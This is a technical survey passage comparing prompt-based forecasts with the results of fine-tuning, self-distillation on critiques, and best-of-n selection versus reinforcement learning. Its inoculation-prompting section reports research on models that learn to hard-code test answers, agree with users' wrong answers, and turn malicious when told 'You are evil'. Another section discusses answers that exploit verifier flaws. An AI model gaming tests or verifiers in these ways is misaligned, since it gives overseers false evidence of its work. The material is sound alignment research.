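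A similar problem appeared when the team applied another successful method to Claude Sonnet 4. This method asks the fixed strong model which of two replies is better, using several phrasings and both orders. It then combines the model's preferences with the weak labels to estimate the true labels, and the student trains on those estimates. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 with the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it added half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The fixed model's preferences were too slight to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, since they allowed only a one-token answer with no reasoning. Because the training data in a method like this depends on the fixed model's answers, checking those answers before training could have revealed the problem.

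### Facts in a prompt and facts in the weights

It is hard to test with weak labels whether prompts and training teach the same things, because the model may already know the answers. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by inventing the facts. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt (called in-context learning, which doesn't change the weights) or through fine-tuning, and then asked questions that required it to use the information in a new way.

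One dataset had 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities, which Berglund and colleagues had created to study the reversal curse, in which a model fine-tuned on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" often cannot name the film's director. For some celebrities, the training data always gave the name before the description, while for others, separate examples gave both orders. The test described a celebrity from the first group and offered the right name and three wrong ones.

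With the whole dataset in its prompt, Gemini answered almost every question correctly. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, it got almost none right, although guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model had learned which names tend to appear at the end of a sentence, so it preferred names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question. This misled it on every question about the first group.

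The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues made up 100 comparisons between imaginary things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked for the reverse. The prompt again did better, but by less, possibly because nonsense words make long prompts harder to use. In-context performance on the celebrity questions also dropped when the team replaced the names with nonsense. On 69 simple syllogisms, fine-tuning beat chance, but the prompt did much better.

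The richest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, again with invented words. This time, fine-tuning produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings may associate eagles with birds without reversing anything. The prompt still did better overall, but neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the data. With a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning did better than the prompt on some questions, including syllogisms. Small students in Burns and colleagues' experiment similarly gained more from training than from five labels in a prompt.

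Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a model read the facts in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the model with the facts in its prompt, and in many cases better. The added conclusions were already implicit in the original data, but the model had not learned to draw them from fine-tuning on that data alone.

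This suggests that a prompt test of reviewer feedback will overstate the gain from training when success depends on applying a comment in a way it doesn't state. Training the model on the outputs it produces with the comment in its prompt should narrow the gap, which is the idea behind self-distillation on critiques.

Fine-tuning sometimes works better than prompting. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow explicit rules. Models had to identify which strings obeyed the rules. Fine-tuning was better on strings similar to the examples, and the two methods were equally good on strings of a different kind. They generalized in similar ways at first, but less so as more examples improved both. In-context learning also depended more on which tokens the strings contained, even when the rules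 were the same.

These results fit a smaller experiment in which Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini an invented mathematical procedure. Putting examples in the prompt worked better when there were few of them, but fine-tuning kept improving as the number grew. A prompt test may therefore understate what training achieves when there are many examples and the test questions closely resemble them.

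### Is in-context learning a hidden form of training?

There is a theoretical argument that in-context learning and training are closer than these experiments suggest. It begins with linear regression, in which a model with a single weight w predicts y as w × x. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weight in the direction that most quickly reduces the error. Starting from w = 0, one step on N examples with squared error gives

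w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and answer of example i, and η is the step size. The prediction for a new input x is then

wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

The right-hand side can be computed without storing a weight. It is the sum of the examples' answers, each multiplied by the product of that example's input and the new input. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, use an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of the prompt. In its simplest form, attention computes sums of this kind.

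With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. An attention layer with the same two examples in its prompt can produce the same prediction by computing 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), without any change to its own weights.

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers made only of attention layers on simple regression problems. They found strong evidence that the networks had learned to perform gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Deeper networks learned an accelerated version. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) analyzes mathematically how training can lead to a variant of this solution that rescales each step to suit the data. Dai and colleagues (2023) made a similar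 claim about GPT models and supported it by comparing the effects of examples in the prompt with those of fine-tuning.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi were more sceptical in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). They objected that the small transformers were trained directly on in-context regression, while language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. They also found that in-context learning and gradient descent responded differently to the order of the examples and changed a pretrained Llama model's output probabilities in different ways.

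*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) challenges the measurements behind the claim for real models. Untrained networks, which cannot learn in context, scored about as high as trained ones on the usual measures of similarity to gradient descent. The paper also points out that when a model reads a prompt, information flows only upward through the layers, so a lower layer cannot respond to anything a higher layer computes from the same tokens. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates the error at the output and uses it to correct every layer.

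The celebrity experiment, where one method scored near 100% and the other near zero on the same questions, is also evidence against equivalence. Even in the small transformers, the equivalence is narrow, because attention imitates a step of gradient descent on a tiny regression model, not on the transformer itself. The argument doesn't imply that a language model with examples in its prompt will behave like the same model after fine-tuning on them.

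### When the prompt's effect predicts its opposite

In one line of research, a prompt's effect on a fixed model helps predict the result of training, but in reverse. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that teach a useful skill along with a bad habit. In one dataset, programs passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. An inoculation prompt openly asks for the bad habit during training, and developers remove the prompt afterwards. Models trained this way showed less of the habit than models trained on the same examples with ordinary prompts, and they largely kept the useful skill.

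A likely reason is that training has less to change when the prompt already makes the bad behaviour probable. For a single token, the standard fine-tuning loss pushes up the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the request to hard-code an answer raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Lampinen and colleagues found that the model learned more from their expanded datasets when each sentence was a separate training example. They suspected a similar effect, in which earlier sentences in a document had made later ones too easy to predict.

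If this is right, prompts that bring out more of the bad habit before training should suppress more of it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues tested this by correlating how strongly each prompt elicited the habit from the original model with how well the prompt worked in training. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Bad habit | Model | Correlation |
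|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding the answer to a test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Writing toxic replies | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Hard-coding the answer to a test | Qwen 2 7B base | No prompt elicited the habit |

Wichers and colleagues call elicitation strength a good predictor, but the correlations vary widely. Squaring them shows that a linear prediction accounts for 81% of the variation in the best case and about a third in the two weakest. The calculations also included neutral and irrelevant instructions, such as a request to answer in English. Part of each correlation may therefore reflect the easy distinction between relevant and irrelevant prompts, while a developer mostly needs to choose among relevant ones.

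The test was better at ruling out bad prompts than at finding the best. In the experiment on agreeing with users, every instruction that failed to increase agreement before training also failed as an inoculation, but three that increased it strongly didn't work well. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" also made the prompt much less effective. With Mixtral, though, an example of a hard-coded program elicited no hard-coding before training and still worked well as an inoculation.

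The test had nothing to measure for the Qwen model in the last row. Wichers and colleagues think that this model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, ignored the request. Yet some of the same prompts worked well in training. With two of the four, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, although every program it trained on was hard-coded. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) similarly reports that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to elicit it, possibly because the original model refused. A reworded request to play a villainous adviser was more successful. A weak effect before training may therefore show only that the model didn't comply with that particular wording.

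The prediction also applies only to behaviour without the prompt. Tan and colleagues (2025), who developed inoculation prompting independently, trained a model on insecure code with a prompt describing it as malicious. The model behaved normally by default but could still turn malicious when told "You are evil", and to some extent when told that it writes insecure code. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to follow requests for the bad behaviour. Preliminary results also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because the model stops treating the prompt as a request. All of these models learned from fixed examples, and Wichers and colleagues left reinforcement learning to later work.

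## Does a model's revision after critique forecast what it learns from that critique?

Several groups have measured both how well a model revises with critiques in its prompt and what it learns from training on them, and a few used the same model for both. Most used self-distillation, in which the model with the critique in its prompt serves as the teacher. The quality of the revisions then indicates how good the teacher is, and the improvement after training shows how much the student has learned.

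### How self-distillation uses a critique

Take the median function that fails on lists of even length. The model writes this program unaided, and the critic comments on the mistake. In the usual form of self-distillation, training doesn't use a revised program. Instead, the teacher, which sees the comment, and the student, which doesn't, both go through the original program and give probabilities for the next token at every position. The loss for one answer is

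L = Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y before t) ‖ teacher(· | x, f, y before t) )

where x is the request, f is the critique, y is the original answer, t is a position in it, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. The training step treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Otherwise, as Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out, the teacher could drift towards the student and learn to ignore the critique.

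Suppose that after the line that sorts the list, the student gives a probability of 0.2 to "if", which would begin a check for even length, and 0.8 to "return". With the critique in the prompt, the teacher gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence at this token is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.53 nats. Hübotter and colleagues show that the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's has the same role as the advantage in GRPO. Here it is ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 for "if" and ln(0.3/0.8) = −0.98 for "return". Self-distillation can single out the token that went wrong, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

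*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, an article from the AI company Gensyn, demonstrates this with a small Qwen model and a program with "=" on a line where Python needs "==". When the prompt included a comment on that line, the model's probabilities changed sharply around the mistake and much less elsewhere.

The distillation loss reaches zero only when the student predicts the same thing without the critique as the teacher does with it. Measuring the model with a critique in its prompt therefore comes close to measuring the training target, so it partly predicts the result by construction. Reinforcement learning on scores doesn't use those predictions as a target, so a good forecast there would be more impressive.

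Even under self-distillation, the gain from revision and the gain from training can differ. The student learns one set of probabilities for each request, while critiques vary from answer to answer. If half the critiques raise the probability of "if" to 0.9 and the other half lower it to 0.1, the student that minimizes the average loss gives it 0.5. The loop also evaluates a complete revision, whereas the loss scores only the tokens of the original answer. Training may therefore make a bad step less likely without ever showing the model a good program.

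### A weak critic in the loop and in training

Jin and colleagues come closest to a direct test with a weak critic. They had the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 revise its answers after comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter version. Its accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether responses follow precise formatting instructions, rose from 61.61% to 72.11%. Two unaided attempts, with a perfect judge choosing between them, would have reached only 67.99%, so an extra attempt alone doesn't explain the gain.

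For training, Phi-4 wrote eight answers to each of 2,500 other requests. The weak model commented on the answers, and Phi-4 revised them. Jin and colleagues kept a comment only if it was relevant and useful and the revision was correct. They then applied the loss to the original answers. On the second pass through the requests, the partly trained model wrote new answers and got new comments.

Without any critic at test time, accuracy rose from 61.60% to 68.74% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training). This 7.14-point gain was 68% of the 10.50-point gain in the loop. The final checkpoint reached 68.69%. Earlier in training, accuracy climbed to 68.09% after 8 steps but fell to 64.83% after 14, when the gain from training was only 31% of the gain in the loop. A forecast of the gain's size therefore also depends on when training stops.

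Without the critic's extra fine-tuning and the filter that relied on correct answers, the share might have been lower.

It is also unclear how much of the loop's gain came from the comments, because Jin and colleagues did not have Phi-4 revise without a comment. They did test deliberately bad comments. For each request, they looked for a comment that had led Phi-4 to change a correct answer to a wrong one, and attached it to all sixteen of Phi-4's attempts. The share of requests with at least one correct result was still 87.99%, compared with 77.82% with no comments and 90.76% when each attempt had its own comment. This suggests that much of the gain came from revising itself. In the loop, Phi-4 had its whole first answer in context as it revised, but the teacher in the loss had only the request, the comment and the answer up to the current token. If having the whole answer in context was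 what helped Phi-4, the teacher's lack of it might explain part of the missing 32%.

The loop and training results on science questions aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and different questions. In the loop, Phi-4's accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA rose from 50.51% to 51.99%. The training experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and easier GPQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then ended at 39.26%, a final gain of about one question on a 121-question test. The training loss, which should fall as the student approaches its teacher, rose from 4 to 16, whereas it fell from 10 to less than 2 in the instruction-following experiment. Jin and colleagues suspect that weak critiques are a noisier guide when an answer requires several exact steps.

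### Four kinds of feedback on one model

Hübotter and colleagues varied the feedback but kept the model and problems the same, so their experiment also tests whether one can identify the best feedback by putting it in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The feedback came from running unit tests on the programs, not from a critic.

The model solved 27.9% of the problems unaided. With the error message from a failed attempt in its prompt, it solved 32.5%. With a correct program from another of its own attempts, where it had produced one, it solved 42.4%, and with both kinds of feedback 42.5%. Adding the failed attempt to both lowered this to 39.3%, because the model tended to repeat its mistake. After self-distillation, the model working alone solved 39.9% when trained with error messages, 42.6% with correct programs, 48.3% with both,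 and 44.5% with both plus the failed attempt.

The prompt test correctly ranked the best and the worst feedback, and it put five of the six pairs in the right order. But it separated the top two by only 0.1 points, well within the margin of error, while training separated them by 5.7 points. A developer relying on this test would have seen no reason to use error messages once correct programs were available.

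In all four cases the student finished above the level its teacher had started from. One reason is that the improved model keeps making new attempts and getting new feedback on them, so training resembles many rounds of a critique loop more than a single round. The teacher also improves, since it shares the student's weights, but that seems to matter less. With a teacher frozen at its initial weights, the student still reached 48.8% at its best. When Hübotter and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on successful answers from the initial teacher, it reached 42.7%, almost exactly the teacher's 42.5%. The prompt test therefore predicted the result of simple imitation far better than the result of repeated feedback.

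Another likely reason the student overtook its teacher is that it was trained and tested on the same 131 problems. Training used half of the unit tests, and the final measurement used all of them. The student might not have overtaken its teacher on new problems, where it would not have had this practice, which a fixed model never gets.

Hübotter and colleagues also asked whether self-distillation depends on how well a model learns from its prompt. They used model size as a stand-in for this ability, because earlier research had established that larger models are better at in-context learning. Self-distillation's lead over GRPO grew with model size, from small for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to large for the one with 8 billion. An older Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this pattern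 to larger models' better in-context learning, but they did not compare each model's in-context gain with its gain from training. The results fit the idea that a loop with no effect is a bad sign for self-distillation, but they don't show that the size of the in-context gain predicts how much a model gains from training.

### Training on the revisions

Developers can also train a model directly on revised answers. The best-known early case is Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022). A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using written principles and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on an AI model's preferences between answers. The fine-tuning relied on the assumption at issue here, that a model can learn to do without a critique what it does with one in its prompt.

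In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the same critic in a critique loop and in training. The critic and the answering model were both 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. In the loop, the critic raised accuracy from 54.8% to 63.3% on GSM8K and from 17.2% to 24.3% on the harder MATH set.

They then trained the answering model in two ways. In the first, self-improvement, the model attempted the training problems many times and learned from its correct solutions. In the second, the critic also commented on the wrong attempts, and the model learned from its correct revisions too. Tested without the critic, the first model scored 64.6% on GSM8K and 20.2% on MATH, and the second scored 75.5% and 31.3%. Critiques added about 11 points in training on both benchmarks, more than the 8.5 and 7.1 points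 they had added in the loop. Gains were largest on hard problems both in the loop and in training, so the loop also indicated where training would help most.

After this training, the critic's comments at test time added only 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on MATH. Xi and colleagues take this as a sign that training had distilled the critic into the model. Another explanation may be that this critic could not catch the remaining errors. But with majority voting over five answers, the comments still added 2.7 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH.

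In *Critique-Guided Distillation*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) kept the critique in the prompt during training and removed it only afterwards. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters criticised the answers of one with 8 billion and wrote improved versions. The small model learned to produce the improved answer from the question, its own attempt and the critique. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.3% to 46.9%, compared with 43.7% after fine-tuning on the large model's improved answers without critiques in the prompt. The critiques seem to have made the examples more instructive. But the large model also wrote the improved answers, so the gain is weak evidence of what the small model could have done with a critique alone.

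Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also claim to prove that conditioning on a critique always brings a model's predictions closer to the target answers, but they apply Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. If critiques are unrelated to the right answer, conditioning on them can only increase the average divergence from the target or leave it unchanged. A critique must carry information about the right answer to help, so neither gain is guaranteed.

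### The form of the feedback

Two comments that contain the same correction can have different effects when used for training. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, the paper behind Gensyn's article, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 282 mathematics problems. With GRPO and a reward for correct final answers, the model solved 19.72% of 30 held-out problems, averaged over twelve attempts at each. Self-distillation reached 30.56% with a reference solution in the teacher's prompt, and 35.83% when the prompt instead contained a step-by-step critique from a 32-billion-parameter model.

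Kara and Ersoy explain the critique's advantage by looking at individual tokens. A reference solution usually takes a different route from the student's attempt, so the teacher disfavours the student's wording even where the reasoning is sound. The critic in this experiment copied correct steps word for word and rewrote only the faulty ones, which confined the correction to the errors. When the critic wrote "This step is correct" instead of copying the step, the teacher again disfavoured sound reasoning.

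The test had only 30 problems, and these figures are for the checkpoint of each method that scored best on them. The 5.27-point difference between critique and reference solution corresponds to 19 of 360 answers. In the comparison with GRPO, some of the benefit of self-distillation may have come from the model's reasoning mode rather than the feedback, because the teacher ran in that mode and the student did not.

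A critique loop would probably not have shown which feedback works better for training, because the model's revisions would have looked excellent with either kind. A model with a reference solution in its prompt can copy the answer, however the solution is worded. The critic had also seen the reference solution, so its corrected steps could give the answer away too.

Feedback can also reach the model indirectly, through a grader. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert and commented on a limited number of the stories. Ye and Benton trained a second copy of Qwen to grade stories without the expert's comments as it had graded them with the comments, then used its scores to train the writer. This recovered about 80% of the improvement from training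 on the expert's own scores. Putting guidance based on the expert's comments into the grader's prompt, without changing its weights, recovered at most 35%.

The 80% is a share of what ideal training would achieve, not of an in-context gain, so it is not comparable with the 68% from Jin and colleagues. Ye and Benton also used the expert's feedback to revise the writer's prompt, without any training, but the stories did not improve. On a second task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment, the same approach recovered 25% of the possible improvement, while training with a fine-tuned grader recovered all of it. A developer who judged the feedback by its effect in the prompt would have dismissed it in the first case and badly underrated it in the second. However, the prompt contained only general advice condensed from feedback on many answers, which is harder to use than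 a comment on the specific answer being revised, and training used more feedback.

### What a filter removes

The in-context gain counts both the answers that revision fixes and the ones it breaks, but training often uses only the fixes. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 programs right, and its revisions fix 10 wrong ones and break 10 right ones, so the loop gains nothing. A filter like the one in Jin and colleagues' experiment would discard every comment that led to a wrong revision, leaving the 10 repairs and the 40 programs that stayed correct. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, the critic was never given a correct attempt during training, so there were no correct programs to break. Both methods can therefore get good training examples from a critic that produces no net gain in the loop.

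A developer could get a closer forecast by applying the same filter to the loop and counting only the comments that pass it. Filtering still requires correct answers, and without them the spoiled programs go into training along with the repaired ones.

### Comments that spread to other requests

In a critique loop, a comment accompanies only the answer it concerns, whereas training on it changes the model for every request. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied feedback that applies only to some requests, such as an instruction to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation. They collected 100 such pieces of feedback and scored how far Mistral 7B's responses changed in the requested direction. On relevant requests, 0 meant no improvement and 1 meant the model went from not complying at all to complying fully. On irrelevant requests, they measured any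 change in the behaviour, so the ideal score was 0.

| Use of the feedback | Relevant requests | Irrelevant requests |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, weights fixed | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Fine-tuning on revised responses | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| DPO, preferring revised to original responses | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| DPO plus training to leave other responses alone | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Training retained between 48% and 83% of the effect the feedback had in the prompt, depending only on the training method. With plain DPO, behaviour changed more where the feedback didn't apply than where it did. Stephan and colleagues' method, the last in the table, kept most of the intended effect and changed behaviour much less where the feedback didn't apply.

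The feedback also spread to irrelevant requests when it was only in the prompt, despite an instruction to apply it selectively. A developer can therefore estimate spreading before training by putting a comment in the prompt of unrelated requests and seeing what changes. In this experiment, the estimate would have been about right for DPO and nearly twice the actual amount for fine-tuning on revised responses. Spreading is less of a problem for methods like Constitutional AI, whose principles are mostly meant to apply everywhere.

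Training can also damage skills unrelated to the feedback. After Hübotter and colleagues trained their model on programming, its average on other benchmarks fell from 43.5% to 42.4%, a smaller loss than with GRPO. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report a much larger drop, from 76.9% to 55.6% on IFEval, in a Llama model they fine-tuned to write critiques rather than improved answers. A critique loop can't show such losses because it doesn't change the model.

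### Gains that need the loop

Some critiques contain information that a model can't work out from the request, such as the result of running one program. The model can use that result to revise the program, but it can't learn to predict the result for the next one. Even when a model could learn the general lesson, training may not require it to.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a much larger Qwen model as critic. One experiment applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the whole loop, rewarding both the first answer and the revision. Revisions improved, but on most tasks first answers were no better than after reinforcement learning without comments. On those tasks, the model had learned to make better use of a critic that would not be available later.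 On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, for example, the model went from 5.8% to 35.2% with comments and to 37.3% without. The exception was a puzzle about grids of zeros and ones, where comments raised the result from 12.5% to 95.0%.

Song and colleagues then trained the model to produce its revised answer from the original request alone. The accuracy of its first answers to the truth-teller puzzles rose to 80.2%. The advantage over reinforcement learning without comments was much smaller on the MATH500 benchmark, at 54.8% against 52.6%.

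The strength of this training depends on what each revision's reward is compared with. If developers subtract the average reward of all the revisions, as GRPO would, then when every revision in a group is correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With eight revisions that are each correct 95% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers, so a correct revision still gets a positive advantage as long as some first answers fail.

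Another of their methods also trains the model to predict the critic's comments during reinforcement learning. It scored even higher on the truth-teller puzzles, at 88.0%. It also rewarded correct answers throughout, unlike the fine-tuning that damaged Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' model. A critique loop doesn't directly measure the benefit of predicting comments, because the model learns from a comment whether or not it can use it to revise. A model trained this way can later comment on its own answers, so it can run the loop without a separate critic. This raised accuracy further, but the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

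Feedback that doesn't help in a prompt can sometimes help in training. Song and colleagues tested Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to improve text without changing the model's weights. It raised the story-writing score from 4.20 to 8.25 out of 10, close to the 8.80 achieved by training on revisions, but had no effect on the truth-teller puzzles. Hübotter and colleagues compared training on the feedback from each failure with keeping the failures and feedback in the prompt, using programming problems that their model almost never solved in 64 attempts. Training needed a third as many attempts to reach the same chance of success.

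### The paired measurements

Training helped in every study below where the critique loop had helped the fixed model, but this is weak evidence that the loop can predict *whether* training will help. Most of these results come from papers that propose a training method, and a method that made models worse would be less likely to be published. The studies also can't show how often training fails to help when the loop doesn't help, because only one fixed-model test found no benefit and none found harm. That one test was on story writing, where training did help.

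The in-context gain poorly predicts *how much* training helps. Even excluding the story-writing case and the mismatched science questions, the trained gain ranges from about half to 2.6 times the in-context gain. Gains are in percentage points unless the table gives another unit.

| Study and task | In-context gain | Trained gain | What differed besides training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, instruction-following | 10.5 | 7.1 | Critic fine-tuned before training; comments filtered with correct answers |
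| Jin and colleagues, science | 1.5 | 4.5 at best, 1.0 at the end | Different models and questions; same filter |
| Hübotter and colleagues, error messages | 4.6 | 12.0 | Repeated feedback and practice on the test problems |
| Hübotter and colleagues, correct programs | 14.5 | 14.7 | Same |
| Hübotter and colleagues, both | 14.6 | 20.4 | Same |
| Hübotter and colleagues, both plus the failed attempt | 11.4 | 16.6 | Same |
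| Xi and colleagues, GSM8K | 8.5 | 10.9 more than training without critiques | Critiques of wrong answers only; correct revisions only; several rounds |
| Xi and colleagues, MATH | 7.1 | 11.1 more than training without critiques | Same |
| Stephan and colleagues, conditional instructions | 0.68 on their scale | 0.33 to 0.56 | Training method; extra example requests written by GPT-4 |
| Ye and Benton, story writing | 0% of the possible improvement | About 80% | General advice in the prompt; a trained grader and more feedback in training |

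## Does picking the best of many samples forecast reinforcement learning with the same verifier?

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning can use the same verifier's scores as feedback. In theory, the two should have similar effects as long as the trained model stays close to the original. In experiments, best-of-n sampling has identified useless reward models before training but has often failed to identify the best of the decent ones.

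### How far selection moves a model

Imagine ranking every median function that a model might write by its score. Let u be the probability that a random program from the model scores lower than a particular one. For that program to be the best of n, the other n − 1 must all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n samples could be the program in question. Selection therefore multiplies the program's original probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected programs gives the KL divergence from the original model:

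KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. It grows slowly, to 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used the formula to measure selection and reinforcement learning on the same scale.

The formula assumes that no two programs tie. Pass-or-fail unit tests produce many ties, which makes the divergence smaller. If half of the model's programs pass, best-of-16 almost always returns a passing one, which roughly doubles the probability of each passing program. The divergence is then only about ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

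### What training aims for

Reinforcement learning often includes the same kind of penalty as DPO, so that it tries to maximize the average score minus β × KL. The best possible answer to this problem is the distribution

ideal(y) = original(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where r(y) is the score of answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this distribution into the objective, which becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the ideal one. Training can't change the first term, and the second disappears only when the new model matches the ideal.

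Selection and ideal training thus both multiply each output's original probability by a factor that rises with its score. A pass/fail verifier gives only two scores, and hence only two factors, so for every n some β gives exactly the same distribution. If a verifier accepts 50 of 100 programs and 10 of those 50 are wrong, both methods approach 80% accuracy as n grows or β shrinks. Real training may produce a different distribution, because it doesn't have to keep the accepted programs in their original proportions.

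### A case where the forecast works

Suppose instead that proxy and true reward are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve) with a correlation of 0.6. The verifier then has a selection error of about 0.30. The highest of sixteen random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If an answer's proxy reward is x standard deviations above the mean, its true reward is on average 0.6x standard deviations above its own mean. Best-of-16 therefore raises true reward by about 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 standard deviations on average.

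Ideal training multiplies the bell curve by exp(r/β), which shifts it upwards by 1/β standard deviations without changing its width. The KL divergence is 1/(2β²) nats, so the gain in proxy reward is √(2 × KL). At the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, the proxy gain is 1.92 standard deviations and the gain in true reward is 0.6 × 1.92 = 1.15. The table shows the results for other values of n, with all gains in standard deviations.

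| n | KL in nats | Proxy gain, best-of-n | Proxy gain, ideal training | True gain, best-of-n | True gain, ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 1.94 | 2.06 |

Ideal training is never more than 10% ahead, so here best-of-n forecasts *how much* training helps very well. Ideal training is also hard to beat. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that when true rewards follow a bell curve, no method can gain more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations, even with a perfect verifier.

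At small distances, the two methods should roughly agree even without bell curves. Both still put most of their weight on answers the original model writes fairly often, so the verifier's scores for those answers determine both results. Assuming bell curves extends the agreement to large distances, because it implies that the verifier is as informative about rare answers as about common ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that true reward would then keep rising with proxy reward indefinitely. In their experiments, true reward rose and then fell, so the assumption must fail somewhere for real reward models.

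### Answers that no small sample contains

The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n. Best-of-16 can therefore make an answer at most 16 times as probable, so an answer the model gives once in a million attempts would still appear at most 16 times in a million. The factor exp(r/β) has no such limit. Suppose nearly all answers score 0 and a one-in-a-million answer, perhaps one that exploits a flaw in the verifier, scores 10. In the ideal distribution, its probability is about 2% when β is 1 and 99.8% when β is 0.5. A developer who had looked at 16 samples from the original model, or even 16,000, would probably not have seen it.

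Training can also reinforce such an answer only after the model samples it, but the model changes as training proceeds. If a model learned to imitate its own best-of-16 choices perfectly, and the process were repeated with the trained model, the second round would be equivalent to best-of-256 from the original model. The fourth would be equivalent to best-of-65,536, although no round would draw more than sixteen answers per request. Reinforcement learning doesn't follow this recipe exactly, but its steps compound in a similar way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

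### The overoptimization curves

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the first careful comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, using best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the model.

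Two curves fitted the results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

best-of-n: true reward = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d (a − b ln d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes the later loss from overoptimization. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The training curve bends down more gently because ln d grows more slowly than d. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the researchers who proposed it doubt that it holds near the start. Theory predicts that the two methods agree most closely there.

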